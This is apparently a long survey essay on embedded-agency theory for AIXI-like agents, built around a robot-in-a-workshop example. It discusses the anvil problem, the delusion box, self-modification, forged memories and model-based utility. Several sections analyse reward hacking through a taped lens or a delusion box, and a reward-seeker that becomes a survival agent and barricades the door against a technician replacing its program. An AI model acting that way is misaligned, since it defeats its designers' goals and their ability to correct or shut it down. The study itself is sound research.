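Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI, reports in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. AIXI would watch its arm through its camera, much as a person sees his hand while writing, and so form a model of its hardware. This model might not include the part that produces its choices.

Whether AIXI can also learn about that part depends on what it does after a history containing an action it would never have chosen, which its usual definition leaves open. Suppose engineers pass a current through the robot's chip, so that the arm goes left when the result of the calculation is "right". One version of AIXI takes the recorded action, "left", as given, so it learns what going left does but nothing about the current.

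Another version ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen, given everything it had perceived. It concludes that it chose "right" and that the camera showed the arm going left, so something in the world must have altered the effect of its choice. One can prove that this version handles such interference as well as possible. Let μ be the world, *f* the rule by which the tampering changes actions, and μ*f* the world with the tampering built in. Then

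$$V_{\mu}^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The left side is the value that the recalculating agent, π_off, achieves in the real world while the engineers tamper with it. The right side is the value that an untouched AIXI would achieve in a world whose laws of nature include such interference. From a few harmless experiments, the agent can learn that interference depends on the physical state of the chip. It can then infer that an anvil would cause permanent interference, and perhaps end all future reward.

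This is the most promising reply to Yudkowsky that keeps AIXI mostly as Hutter defined it. It still requires engineers to tamper with the agent carefully first, and the agent never comes to believe that its choices are physical events. It also assumes an ideal agent that can reconstruct its past choices exactly. A real machine with a faster processor might reconstruct better choices than the ones it made, and mistake its earlier limitations for interference. Tampering with its memory of percepts would ruin the reconstruction. More radical repairs make the agent predict its own actions, as joint AIXI does, or give it "bridge hypotheses" that link its computation to physical things.

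### Missing probability as the chance of death

Wyeth makes another correction in the same comments. AIXI already considers histories that end, even without programs that halt, because some programs loop forever without producing another percept. AIXI's designers can't remove all of these programs, since no general method can identify them all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to all possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. A function with this property is called a semimeasure.

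Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. For a history *h* and an action *a*, it is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where ν is the semimeasure and *e* runs over the possible percepts. Suppose the robot considers stepping into the press, and its mixture gives a probability of 0.5 to a dark image, 0.3 to a view of the workshop and nothing to any other percept. The missing 0.2 is its estimated chance of death. Death still counts as zero in the agent's planning, although that number appears nowhere in its definition.

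AIXI therefore does have a hypothesis of death, but this deters it from the anvil only if enough of the weight lies on programs that get stuck at the moment the anvil falls. Other programs get stuck at unrelated points, such as after a thousand steps or when the agent turns left. Bensinger's question about program length applies again to the programs that get stuck at the anvil.

### Shifting every reward

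Adding the same number to every reward usually makes no difference to a reinforcement learner. In the workshop, adding *c* per step raises the value of every plan that lasts for ever by 10*c*, so the ranking of those plans stays the same. But the value of a plan that ends in death doesn't rise by the full 10*c*, so its rank can change.

| Change to every reward | Honest work for ever | Lens taped for ever | Press closes now |
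|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Add 1 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Honest work is always worth 4 less than wireheading, whatever the shift. With no shift, the robot avoids the press. When its designers subtract 1 from every reward, an honest step pays −0.4 and life is worth −4, so a robot that knows no better alternative seeks the press. (A robot that already has the tape is indifferent, because a taped lens now pays exactly 0 per step.)

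Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that brings certain, immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. These theorems don't establish what AIXI will do, because AIXI has to estimate from experience which actions are deadly. An agent whose rewards are always negative would have no reason to use the press if it expected to survive.

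The shift also affects how much risk an agent will accept. Suppose an upgrade would permanently raise the robot's honest reward from 0.6 to 0.7 per step but has a 10% chance of killing it. On the original scale, the upgrade is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is more than the 6 the robot would get without it, so the robot accepts. If 1 is added to every reward, the upgrade is worth 0.9 × 17 = 15.3, which is less than 16, so the robot declines. A designer who shifts the scale for convenience may unintentionally change how readily the agent risks its own destruction.

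Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could exploit this by giving an agent negative rewards. The agent would then have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was able to, which might stop it before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that an agent looking for a way to die would itself be a hazard. Designers could also add an explicit death state and choose its reward, but then the agent's model would have to recognise which events lead to that state.

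### Why survivors feel safe

An agent that doesn't know its environment has a further difficulty because it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one in which all percepts have the same relative probabilities but the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a risky step, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by the probability of surviving that step in the risky environment.

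Suppose each day in the workshop carries a 10% chance of death, and the robot starts with equal weights on the two versions. After 20 days of survival, the ratio of the risky version's weight to the safe version's is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the robot gives the risky version a probability of about 0.11. After 50 days that probability is about 0.005, though the danger each day is still 10%. Only the robot's death could count as evidence for the risky version, and the robot cannot update after it dies. Most robots in this workshop will die within the first week, and those that survive longest will be the most confident that it is safe.

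In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. This doesn't have to make it reckless. In one of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff to certain death. An AIXI that initially gives enough weight to the jump being fatal never jumps. As long as it doesn't jump, the hypotheses that the jump is fatal and that it is safe predict the same experiences, so their relative weights never change and AIXI goes on believing that the jump might kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive every action it could take.

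An AIXI that has never touched the anvil likewise learns nothing about the anvil from its own survival. Without indirect evidence about its hardware, its caution depends on the initial weights it gave its hypotheses. An agent that survives a real risk without noticing it, however, mistakenly takes its survival as evidence that the action was safe.

### The price of exploring enough

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that thorough exploration makes self-destruction more likely, even though the agent learns more. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value attainable from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time. An agent that dies can still meet either definition,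 because it does as well as any agent could from that position.

AIXI does not meet this standard in the following example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives either 0 for ever, or 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to "0 for ever" and 0.25 to "1 from the start". With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward of 1 falls to 1/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the reward would have started at step 5,000. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents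 that never give up.

Their theorem is that, for any event an agent could bring about, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with a probability above some fixed ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or "incapacitated". An agent that can no longer destroy itself counts as incapacitated because, in the real world, almost any ability brings some means of self-destruction with it. The paper's example is a mental hospital that has to take away its patients' pens.

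The proof depends on the agent having to try everything again and again. Suppose a robot returns to the press for ever but would switch it on only three times in its life. Suppose also that another world is identical to the real one, except that the fourth use of the press brings maximal reward for ever. This world is computable, so the agent must eventually do well there too. But because it never uses the press a fourth time, its percepts and actions are the same in both worlds, and it never gets that reward. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, and the same argument works for any finite number of tries. If each use of the press kills with a probability of only 1%, the chance of surviving 500 uses is below 0.7%.

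One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such a possibility.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance and that the chance to destroy itself keeps coming back. It also relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's value never approaches the maximum in the true environment. The workshop violates this assumption because wireheading is a heaven in this sense. A robot that tapes its lens gets the maximum reward of 1.0 forever and could stop looking for anything better. This offers little protection, since Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not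 there is a heaven. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for which the opportunity for destruction may still recur, but not with any steady frequency.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. In the limit, Mentee collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because people avoid many complicated and fatal sequences of actions simply by never thinking of trying them. This partly answers Bensinger's objection to training by punishment.

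The mentor's habits protect Mentee only while the mentor is in control. The rest of the time, Mentee maximises expected reward over all computable environments, much as AIXI does. A sensible mentor never climbs into the press, so Mentee never sees what the press does to a robot, and its prediction of what would happen there still depends on its prior.

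## The delusion box and agents whose code can be rewritten

The argument about the anvil depends on AIXI's program lying outside the world it models. In a series of papers from 2011 and 2012, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau moved an agent patterned on AIXI into its environment by degrees. They first gave the agent control over its own observations, then let the environment rewrite the agent's program and memory, and finally had the environment do all the agent's computing. The agent they started from values an action *a*, after a history *h*, as follows:

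$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w\,u(h')+\max_{a'}V(h',a')\Big]$$

Here ρ is the agent's mixture of hypotheses, *o* is the next observation, and *h′* is the history with *a* and *o* added. The utility function *u* scores the new history, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to that step. As in Hutter's formula, the "max" stands for the agent's own best choice at the next step. The "max" term changes as the agent moves into the world.

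### A box that rewrites observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. At each step the inner environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes observations through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that plays a film regardless of the observation, whereas the taped lens can show only one picture.

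The agent has to learn that its actions have two parts. How soon it uses the box depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the box's existence. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make *p* as high as their arguments need. They compare four agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in the steps they care about.

| Agent | Utility of a step | Steps that count |
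|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations satisfy the goal at that step, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), or minus the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit the history | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

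### Three agents that use the box

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this works, so the plan is worth at least *p* per step. If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns some average reward *r̄* in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, which comes to at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*). Comparing the two shows that the agent will use the box at the latest when

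$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For the robot in the workshop, *r̄* is 0.6 and the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. This bound is cautious because it allows for honest work earning the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. But the robot knows that honest work is worth 6 with or without a box, and that a working tape is worth 10. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, it would tape the lens once 10*p* exceeded 6, so the threshold would be 0.6. If it could peel the tape off after one bad step, it would lose only 0.6 in total from a failure, and the threshold would be about 0.13. The robot's initial probability of 0.1 for Image is below all three thresholds, and the 0.91 it reached after seeing the poster is above them all.

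The goal-seeking agent uses the box on much weaker evidence. Suppose its goal is to see a full bin. Filling the bin takes twelve steps, but the box could show the agent an image of a full bin in two. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, filling the bin is worth at most 2⁻¹² and using the box is worth at least *p* × 2⁻². The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The box can satisfy the goal because the goal refers only to observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that utility functions defined on the agent's model of the world can avoid this problem.

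The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box to make its observations easy to predict. A Bayesian predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes before it has learned an environment *q*, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent makes about a hundred mistakes before learning it. But the environments that contain a delusion box have a larger total weight, say 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent learns that it has a box after about ten mistakes. Once it assigns a probability above one half to having a box, it programs the box to show something trivial and predicts that correctly from then on, without ever learning the rest of the world.

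Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either. This design by Jürgen Schmidhuber rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and if the utility function is the reward, using the box is an improvement.

The reinforcement-learning agent ends up less cut off from the world than the other two, because it needs to alter only the reward and can let the rest of each observation through. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. Ring and Orseau compare the box to human drug use and think the comparison fits the two blinded agents better.

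### Why the knowledge-seeking agent stays out

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as much of its mixture as it can. Suppose it knows that it has a box and has eight equally likely hypotheses left about a locked cupboard, each predicting a different set of results for three yes-or-no tests. If their total weight is 1, the agent's utility is −1. After the three tests, only one hypothesis remains, with a weight of 1/8, so the utility rises to −0.125. If the agent instead spends that time watching a film it programmed into the box, all eight hypotheses predict the same film and the utility stays at −1.

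In general, every environment that contains a box predicts the output of the agent's own program, so that output can't rule any of them out. Their total weight is greater than the weight of the one true environment, so the agent can always learn more by looking at the world. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained informally that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but he wasn't sure.

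The formal claim is narrower and covers only an ideal agent that already knows the true environment and plans as well as possible, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. It also rules out only consistent use of the box. An agent that wasn't sure it had a box could learn something by trying it once.

But knowledge-seeking has its own form of self-delusion. The 2011 agent assumes a deterministic world, so it treats noise as information. Every random dot on a detuned television rules out the programs that predicted a different one, and new dots keep appearing. Orseau told MIRI that the agent might therefore stare at the screen for ever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. He, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter were then finishing a version for random environments that does not have this defect.

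The argument also relies on the agent having unlimited computing power. A real robot could program its box to display the digits of a number it had never calculated, and each digit would give it new information even though it had written the program.

Ring and Orseau's conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence seems too strong. The workshop's owners want bolts in a bin, and a knowledge-seeking robot would drop bolts only for as long as it learned something from doing so. It resists the box because the box can't supply the knowledge it wants, which is little help to designers who want an agent to pursue something else. It also has to explore very thoroughly. Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that for some choices of horizon the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal at gaining knowledge. Cohen and colleagues'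 theorem about thorough explorers destroying themselves concerns reward, so it doesn't apply directly, but an agent that wants to know everything has an obvious reason to find out what the press does.

### Letting the world rewrite the program

So far, the box cannot harm the agents, because nothing can change the program that makes their choices. Orseau told MIRI that the dualistic framework is fairly safe as long as the robot's skull is unbreakable and nothing outside affects the way it computes. He expected future systems to face a vast number of attempts to modify them, and source code is easier to tamper with than a brain.

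In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) first considered agents that could rewrite themselves, in an environment that could read their program but not change it. They presented these agents with the "Simpleton Gambit", which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* defines as an offer of extremely high reward on condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts if it believes the offer. If the offer is false, the agent has become a simpleton without getting the promised reward, and can no longer change its mind. If the robot is offered a reward of 1 for ever, and would earn nothing as a simpleton without that reward, it should accept only when it gives the offer a probability above 0.6.

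Ring and Orseau call agents "mortal" if they can lose their ability to pursue their utility function in this way. An agent dies in this sense when its program is replaced. Observations may continue afterwards, whereas they stop if death is interpreted as missing probability.

In their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau then let the environment write as well as read. The agent's action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's own next program. The environment returns an observation *x* and a program *c*, which may or may not be the one the agent proposed. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs *c* to produce the next action. The agent's original program values its actions by

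$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o=(x,c)}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w\,u(h')+V\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big]$$

where *c*(*h′*) is the action that program *c* would choose after the history *h′*. This has taken the place of the "max". Unlike AIXI, the new agent predicts which program will be running and what that program would do. If it expects the environment to respond to some action by installing the simpleton, it values that action by what the simpleton would go on to achieve.

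The agent still scores those results with its present utility function, even if the new program would have a different one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent both anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. The formula meets both conditions, so it gives the agent no reason to replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. However, if that function is the reward, the agent would still choose the delusion box.

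### Reward-seeking turns into survival

To see what these agents do, Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose only aim is to stay as it is. It gets a utility of 1 at each step where its program is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

They then give a reinforcement-learning agent a delusion box and make two simplifying assumptions. First, the environment can change the agent's program only into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action and always sets the box to report a reward of 0. Second, the agent can alter its reward without losing information about the world, because the rest of its observation also contains the original reward.

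Under these assumptions, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an ideal survival agent:

1. While its original program is running, the agent sets the box to report a reward of 1. If it received less than 1, it would not be acting optimally.
2. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is running, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1.
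4. The two agents care about the same future steps, so they rank all plans in the same way.

With the box, the agent already receives the maximum reward at every step, so it can gain nothing more from the world. It can only lose the program that keeps the box running. Suppose the robot has a delusion box and there is a 2% chance at each step that a technician will install the simpleton. The robot's future is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.5, instead of 10. If barricading the door means giving up one step's reward but keeps the technician out afterwards, the plan is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 10, or about 8.8, so the robot barricades the door. It does this even though it wasn't designed to fear death, and it no longer cares about the bolts.

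The result depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If the new program left the box reporting a reward of 1, the formula would assign the agent's future the same value with or without the change, and the agent would have no reason to resist. The taped lens is closer to this case, because tape stays up by itself. A robot with a taped lens would defend the tape, but it would defend its own program only against replacements that might take the tape down. Ring and Orseau claim only that real reinforcement-learning agents would behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That condition seems to hold here, because a technician who replaces a wireheading robot's program would presumably also remove the tape.

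The survival agent isn't perfectly suited to surviving either. An environment could delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restore it. After this happens enough times, the agent never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even necessary. The agent generally has no use for the delusion box, which can only hide threats from it, unless the environment attacks agents that don't use the box.

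### The other mortal agents

For the goal-seeking agent, using the box conflicts with staying alive, because the agent can't see approaching threats while it is replacing its observations with ones that satisfy the goal. Ring and Orseau expect the agent either to make itself safe first, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to "reach" its goal, or to pursue the goal in the real world. If the real-world route is dangerous, the box becomes more attractive again.

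The prediction-seeking agent faces the same conflict for longer, because it seeks a correct prediction at every step. In Ring and Orseau's example, its simpleton leaves the box open, which lets in many hard-to-predict observations from the real world. The agent therefore has reason to keep its program. But to protect the program it must observe the world, which leads to prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, since a simpleton can't choose informative experiments. Ring and Orseau use a simpler agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it, to explain why this doesn't make the knowledge-seeking agent a survival agent. The simpler agent needs to survive because, if its program is replaced, it sees only zeros and nothing surprises it. But survival alone doesn't produce surprises, so it must also keep investigating the world. They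 describe the mortal knowledge-seeking agent as somewhat more timid than the immortal one.

### Forged memories

An environment that can rewrite an agent's program can also rewrite its memory. Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* keeps the program fixed and lets the environment replace the agent's record of its actions and observations.

An agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false. If the record contains an action that its own program would not have chosen at that point, something has altered the record. But the environment can alter the record without leaving such evidence. Suppose it lets the agent act for ten steps, then deletes the last five and changes the final observation that remains. The agent chooses its next actions based on the altered record, so every action in its memory is one its program would have chosen. The environment can repeat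 this indefinitely, erasing half of the agent's steps without the agent ever finding a contradiction.

A reliable clock would reveal missing steps but not a complete forgery of the right length. In some environments a reinforcement-learning agent eventually stops exploring, and a program can then predict everything it does. A forger can use such a program to write false histories in which the agent acts exactly as it would have. The prediction-seeking agent can be deceived in the same way. Orseau and Ring argue that a forger can deceive the knowledge-seeking agent this way only finitely often, because no program can keep predicting its actions. They admit a gap in the argument, since a forger might be able to turn a true history into a false one without predicting anything.

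An agent that can be made to forget may also do better by acting at random. Consider an environment with two possible actions that resets the agent's memory to the same state at every step. It records the agent's action at the second step and from then on gives a reward of 1 only for the other action. A deterministic agent always has the same memory, so it keeps repeating the same action and gets no reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets 0.5 per step on average, so it does better than AIXI, which is deterministic. In the dualistic setting, acting at random has no advantage because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

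### An agent made only of bits

In all these models, a computer outside the world still runs the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes that computer, building on two earlier definitions. Shane Legg used AIXI's formula to score any agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but it would compute forever without taking a single action. Under Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the optimal program is instead the one that does best on a given machine with limited time and memory.

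Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions and then move the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, which they call space embedding, the environment holds the agent's program and memory, but an unlimited outside computer still runs the program. The agent can now predict changes to its own code, such as an update by its engineers, which neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do. But under space embedding no reinforcement learner can be best in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that reads its program, always gives it a reward of 0, and always gives every other agent a reward of 1.

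In the second stage, space-time embedding, the environment runs the program too. The agent is then just a string of bits in a larger computation, and the definition of the best agent becomes

$$\pi^{*}:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

The string π₁ is the agent's initial state, consisting of its program and memory. It may have at most *l̃* bits, the most its programmers are willing to write. At each later step *t*, the string becomes π_t, and ρ is the probability of π_t given all the string's earlier contents. The function *u* assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the whole sequence up to step *t*, and γ_t is the weight of that step. *V* adds up the expected utility of future steps.

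There are no actions, no observations and no time limit per step. If the environment computes slowly, or overwrites half the string, ρ already includes this. The only maximum is the one in front of the sum, over the initial string. The original agent's formula also took a maximum at every future step, and the mortal agent's formula used the choices its future program would make.

The programmers take that maximum, not the agent. The utility function and the weights are part of the definition of *V*, and the winning string need not contain them in any form. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that determine the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice. The probabilities in ρ are also the programmers' best account of the world. The programmers put candidate strings into that account and compare the results, much as an outsider can solve the five-and-ten problem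 by trying different agents in it. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers are part of the world too, but the formula doesn't describe how they come to make their choice.

One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. It may have to detect and avoid gliders, in which case it will contain the machinery to do so. Once the agent and its surroundings interact, the boundary between them may disappear. From then on, π_t is just the part of the grid that *u* evaluates, and the programmers can extend it to the whole world.

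In the workshop, the choice of window decides whether the best program is a wirehead. Suppose the programmers know the workshop well and have three candidates. One works for ever and stays away from the press. One works for ten steps and then crushes its own computer. The third tapes the lens at once and stops working. The programmers can let *u* count the bolts that fall into the bin, or the reward that arrives in the robot's memory. With the same discounting as before, the programs have these values:

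| Initial program | *u* counts bolts | *u* counts reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works, avoids the press | 6 | 6 |
| Works for ten steps, then uses the press | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Tapes the lens | 0 | 10 |

The self-destructive program scores lower under either measure, because the comparison includes what actually happens after the computer is destroyed. The best string will not send its computer into the press unless doing so serves *u*, however it represents its own survival. The definition therefore removes the anvil problem for the best string, provided the programmers' ρ is accurate. It does not address wireheading, which still depends on the choice of *u*.

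### Whether the definition assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's formula describes a way of learning and planning, and researchers can prove things about an agent that follows it. The space-time formula only defines which string is best. It doesn't show whether that string learns, plans or has a self-model. For an easy enough utility function, the best string might do nothing.

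Orseau had answered similar complaints in his interview with MIRI. Some people worried that the framework had lost the essence of being an agent, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that the framework does allow for stones, and that the real world is like this. If an artificial intelligence can copy itself and spread over many machines, it may be impossible to pick out one entity with one set of inputs. To people who found the framework too hard to use, he replied "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He also thought the framework was a useful reminder that the world differs from textbook simplifications.

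This defends the definition as a standard for judging designs. We can ask how well any proposed agent's initial bits would do in the world as we understand it, even if the agent dies, splits or gets rewritten. The definition is nearly empty as an account of how an intelligent agent works, and Wyeth and Hutter seem to be right on this point. Orseau and Ring partly concede it, writing that we greatly lack insight into ρ, the universe we live in, and that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backward from Russell's because it hides the loop of action and observation.

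They also say the framework avoids the problem of self-reference. An agent inside the world affects the world by computing, so predicting the results of its actions means predicting its own computation. The definition sidesteps this by scoring each string from outside and selecting the highest-scoring one, whether or not that string reasons about itself. But anyone who wants to write a good string still faces the problem.

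Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, did so with a similar model. Their agents approve a change to their own program only if they can prove that it is acceptable. An agent that trusts its successors' reasoning too much may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one that trusts it too little can't approve obviously good ones. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), calls Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. It also reports that one naive way of reasoning in Fallenstein and Soares's model lets an agent put off an important task forever.

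## Utility defined on the world model instead of on the input

The robot tapes the lens because its utility depends on the camera's count. The main proposed fix is to make its utility depend on the actual number of bolts instead. The robot can't observe that number directly, so it must estimate it with its world model, using everything it has seen and done.

A robot built this way values a plan by predicting how many bolts the plan puts into the bin. If it tapes the lens and stops working, no bolts go in, so the plan is worth 0. This holds whether Bin or Image is true, because the two hypotheses disagree only about the reward. When the poster slipped in front of the camera, the reward-maximising robot came to value the tape at about 9.1, but the new robot learns the same fact about its camera and still values the tape at 0. It also has no reason to tape the lens and keep working. If a blind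 robot drops half its bolts on the floor, that plan is worth 3, while working with a clear lens is worth 6.

### Hibbard's model-based agents

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, computes utility in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model *q* of its environment, given its history *h* of actions and observations. It then applies a utility function to the internal states of that model. Since it can't be sure which states the world has passed through, it averages over the possible sequences of states *z*:

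$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The history has to include the agent's actions, because a robot that remembered only what it saw could not tell a picture of a full bin from an actual full bin. If it also remembers taping the lens, it can infer that the image no longer carries any information about the bolts.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent can see the bit and scores 1 whenever its guess at one step matches the bit at the next. It also has a simple delusion box.

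During a training period, the agent learns a model and can discover that the bit and its observation of the bit are different things. If it overrides the observation for a step or two and then switches the box off, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. After training, the agent adopts its final utility function, which its designer had to write before the agent had learned any model. The function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and the hidden bit fits that description.

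The agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess at random on the fourth, so it scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on average. If it leaves the box on, it guesses at random on every step and its average falls to 0.5, so it doesn't keep the box on. This is compatible with Ring and Orseau's results, which concern utility functions that depend only on observations.

Hibbard's general explanation is that such an agent needs accurate estimates of the world, so it has to keep observing it. Defining utility on the model removes the gain from self-delusion, but self-delusion harms the agent only while it still has something to learn. In the example, one clear observation after each random change is enough, so the agent could run the box for the other three steps and lose nothing. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further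 use for observations.

Hibbard offers examples but no general proof. His method also requires designers to know something about the environment in advance. If they defined utility as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent would have to find John Smith and his health in a model it had learned by itself. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model must be accurate. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

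### Value learners

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that designers leave the utility function open. As Hibbard describes it, Dewey's agent assigns a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions and updates these probabilities based on what it observes.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to its owners wanting bolts in the bin and 0.2 to their wanting nuts. Collecting the right item is worth 6 and the wrong one 0. If the robot starts on bolts immediately, it expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If it spends one step asking, it can collect the right item from then on, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The robot therefore asks, although its designers never told it to.

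The proposal needs a rule for what counts as evidence about the owners' wishes. It also needs the robot to keep learning, even if it can rewrite its own learning program.

### Will the agent keep its utility function?

An agent that could gain nothing by taping the lens might still rewrite its utility function so that taping the lens gives it high utility. Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter studied this with agents whose actions each have two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the utility function or the policy for the next step. In their example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board.

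Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it values the future. Let *u* be its current utility function and *u′* the one that its action installs. Let π be its current policy, π′ the policy that will be running after the action, and *h′* the history at that point. There are three ways to value the action:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u'(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

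$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function and assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified self would do.

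Suppose that, during an ordinary step of work, the robot can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its successor would assign the same utility to every outcome, so suppose the successor stops working.

| Way of valuing the future | Keep the function | Install "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
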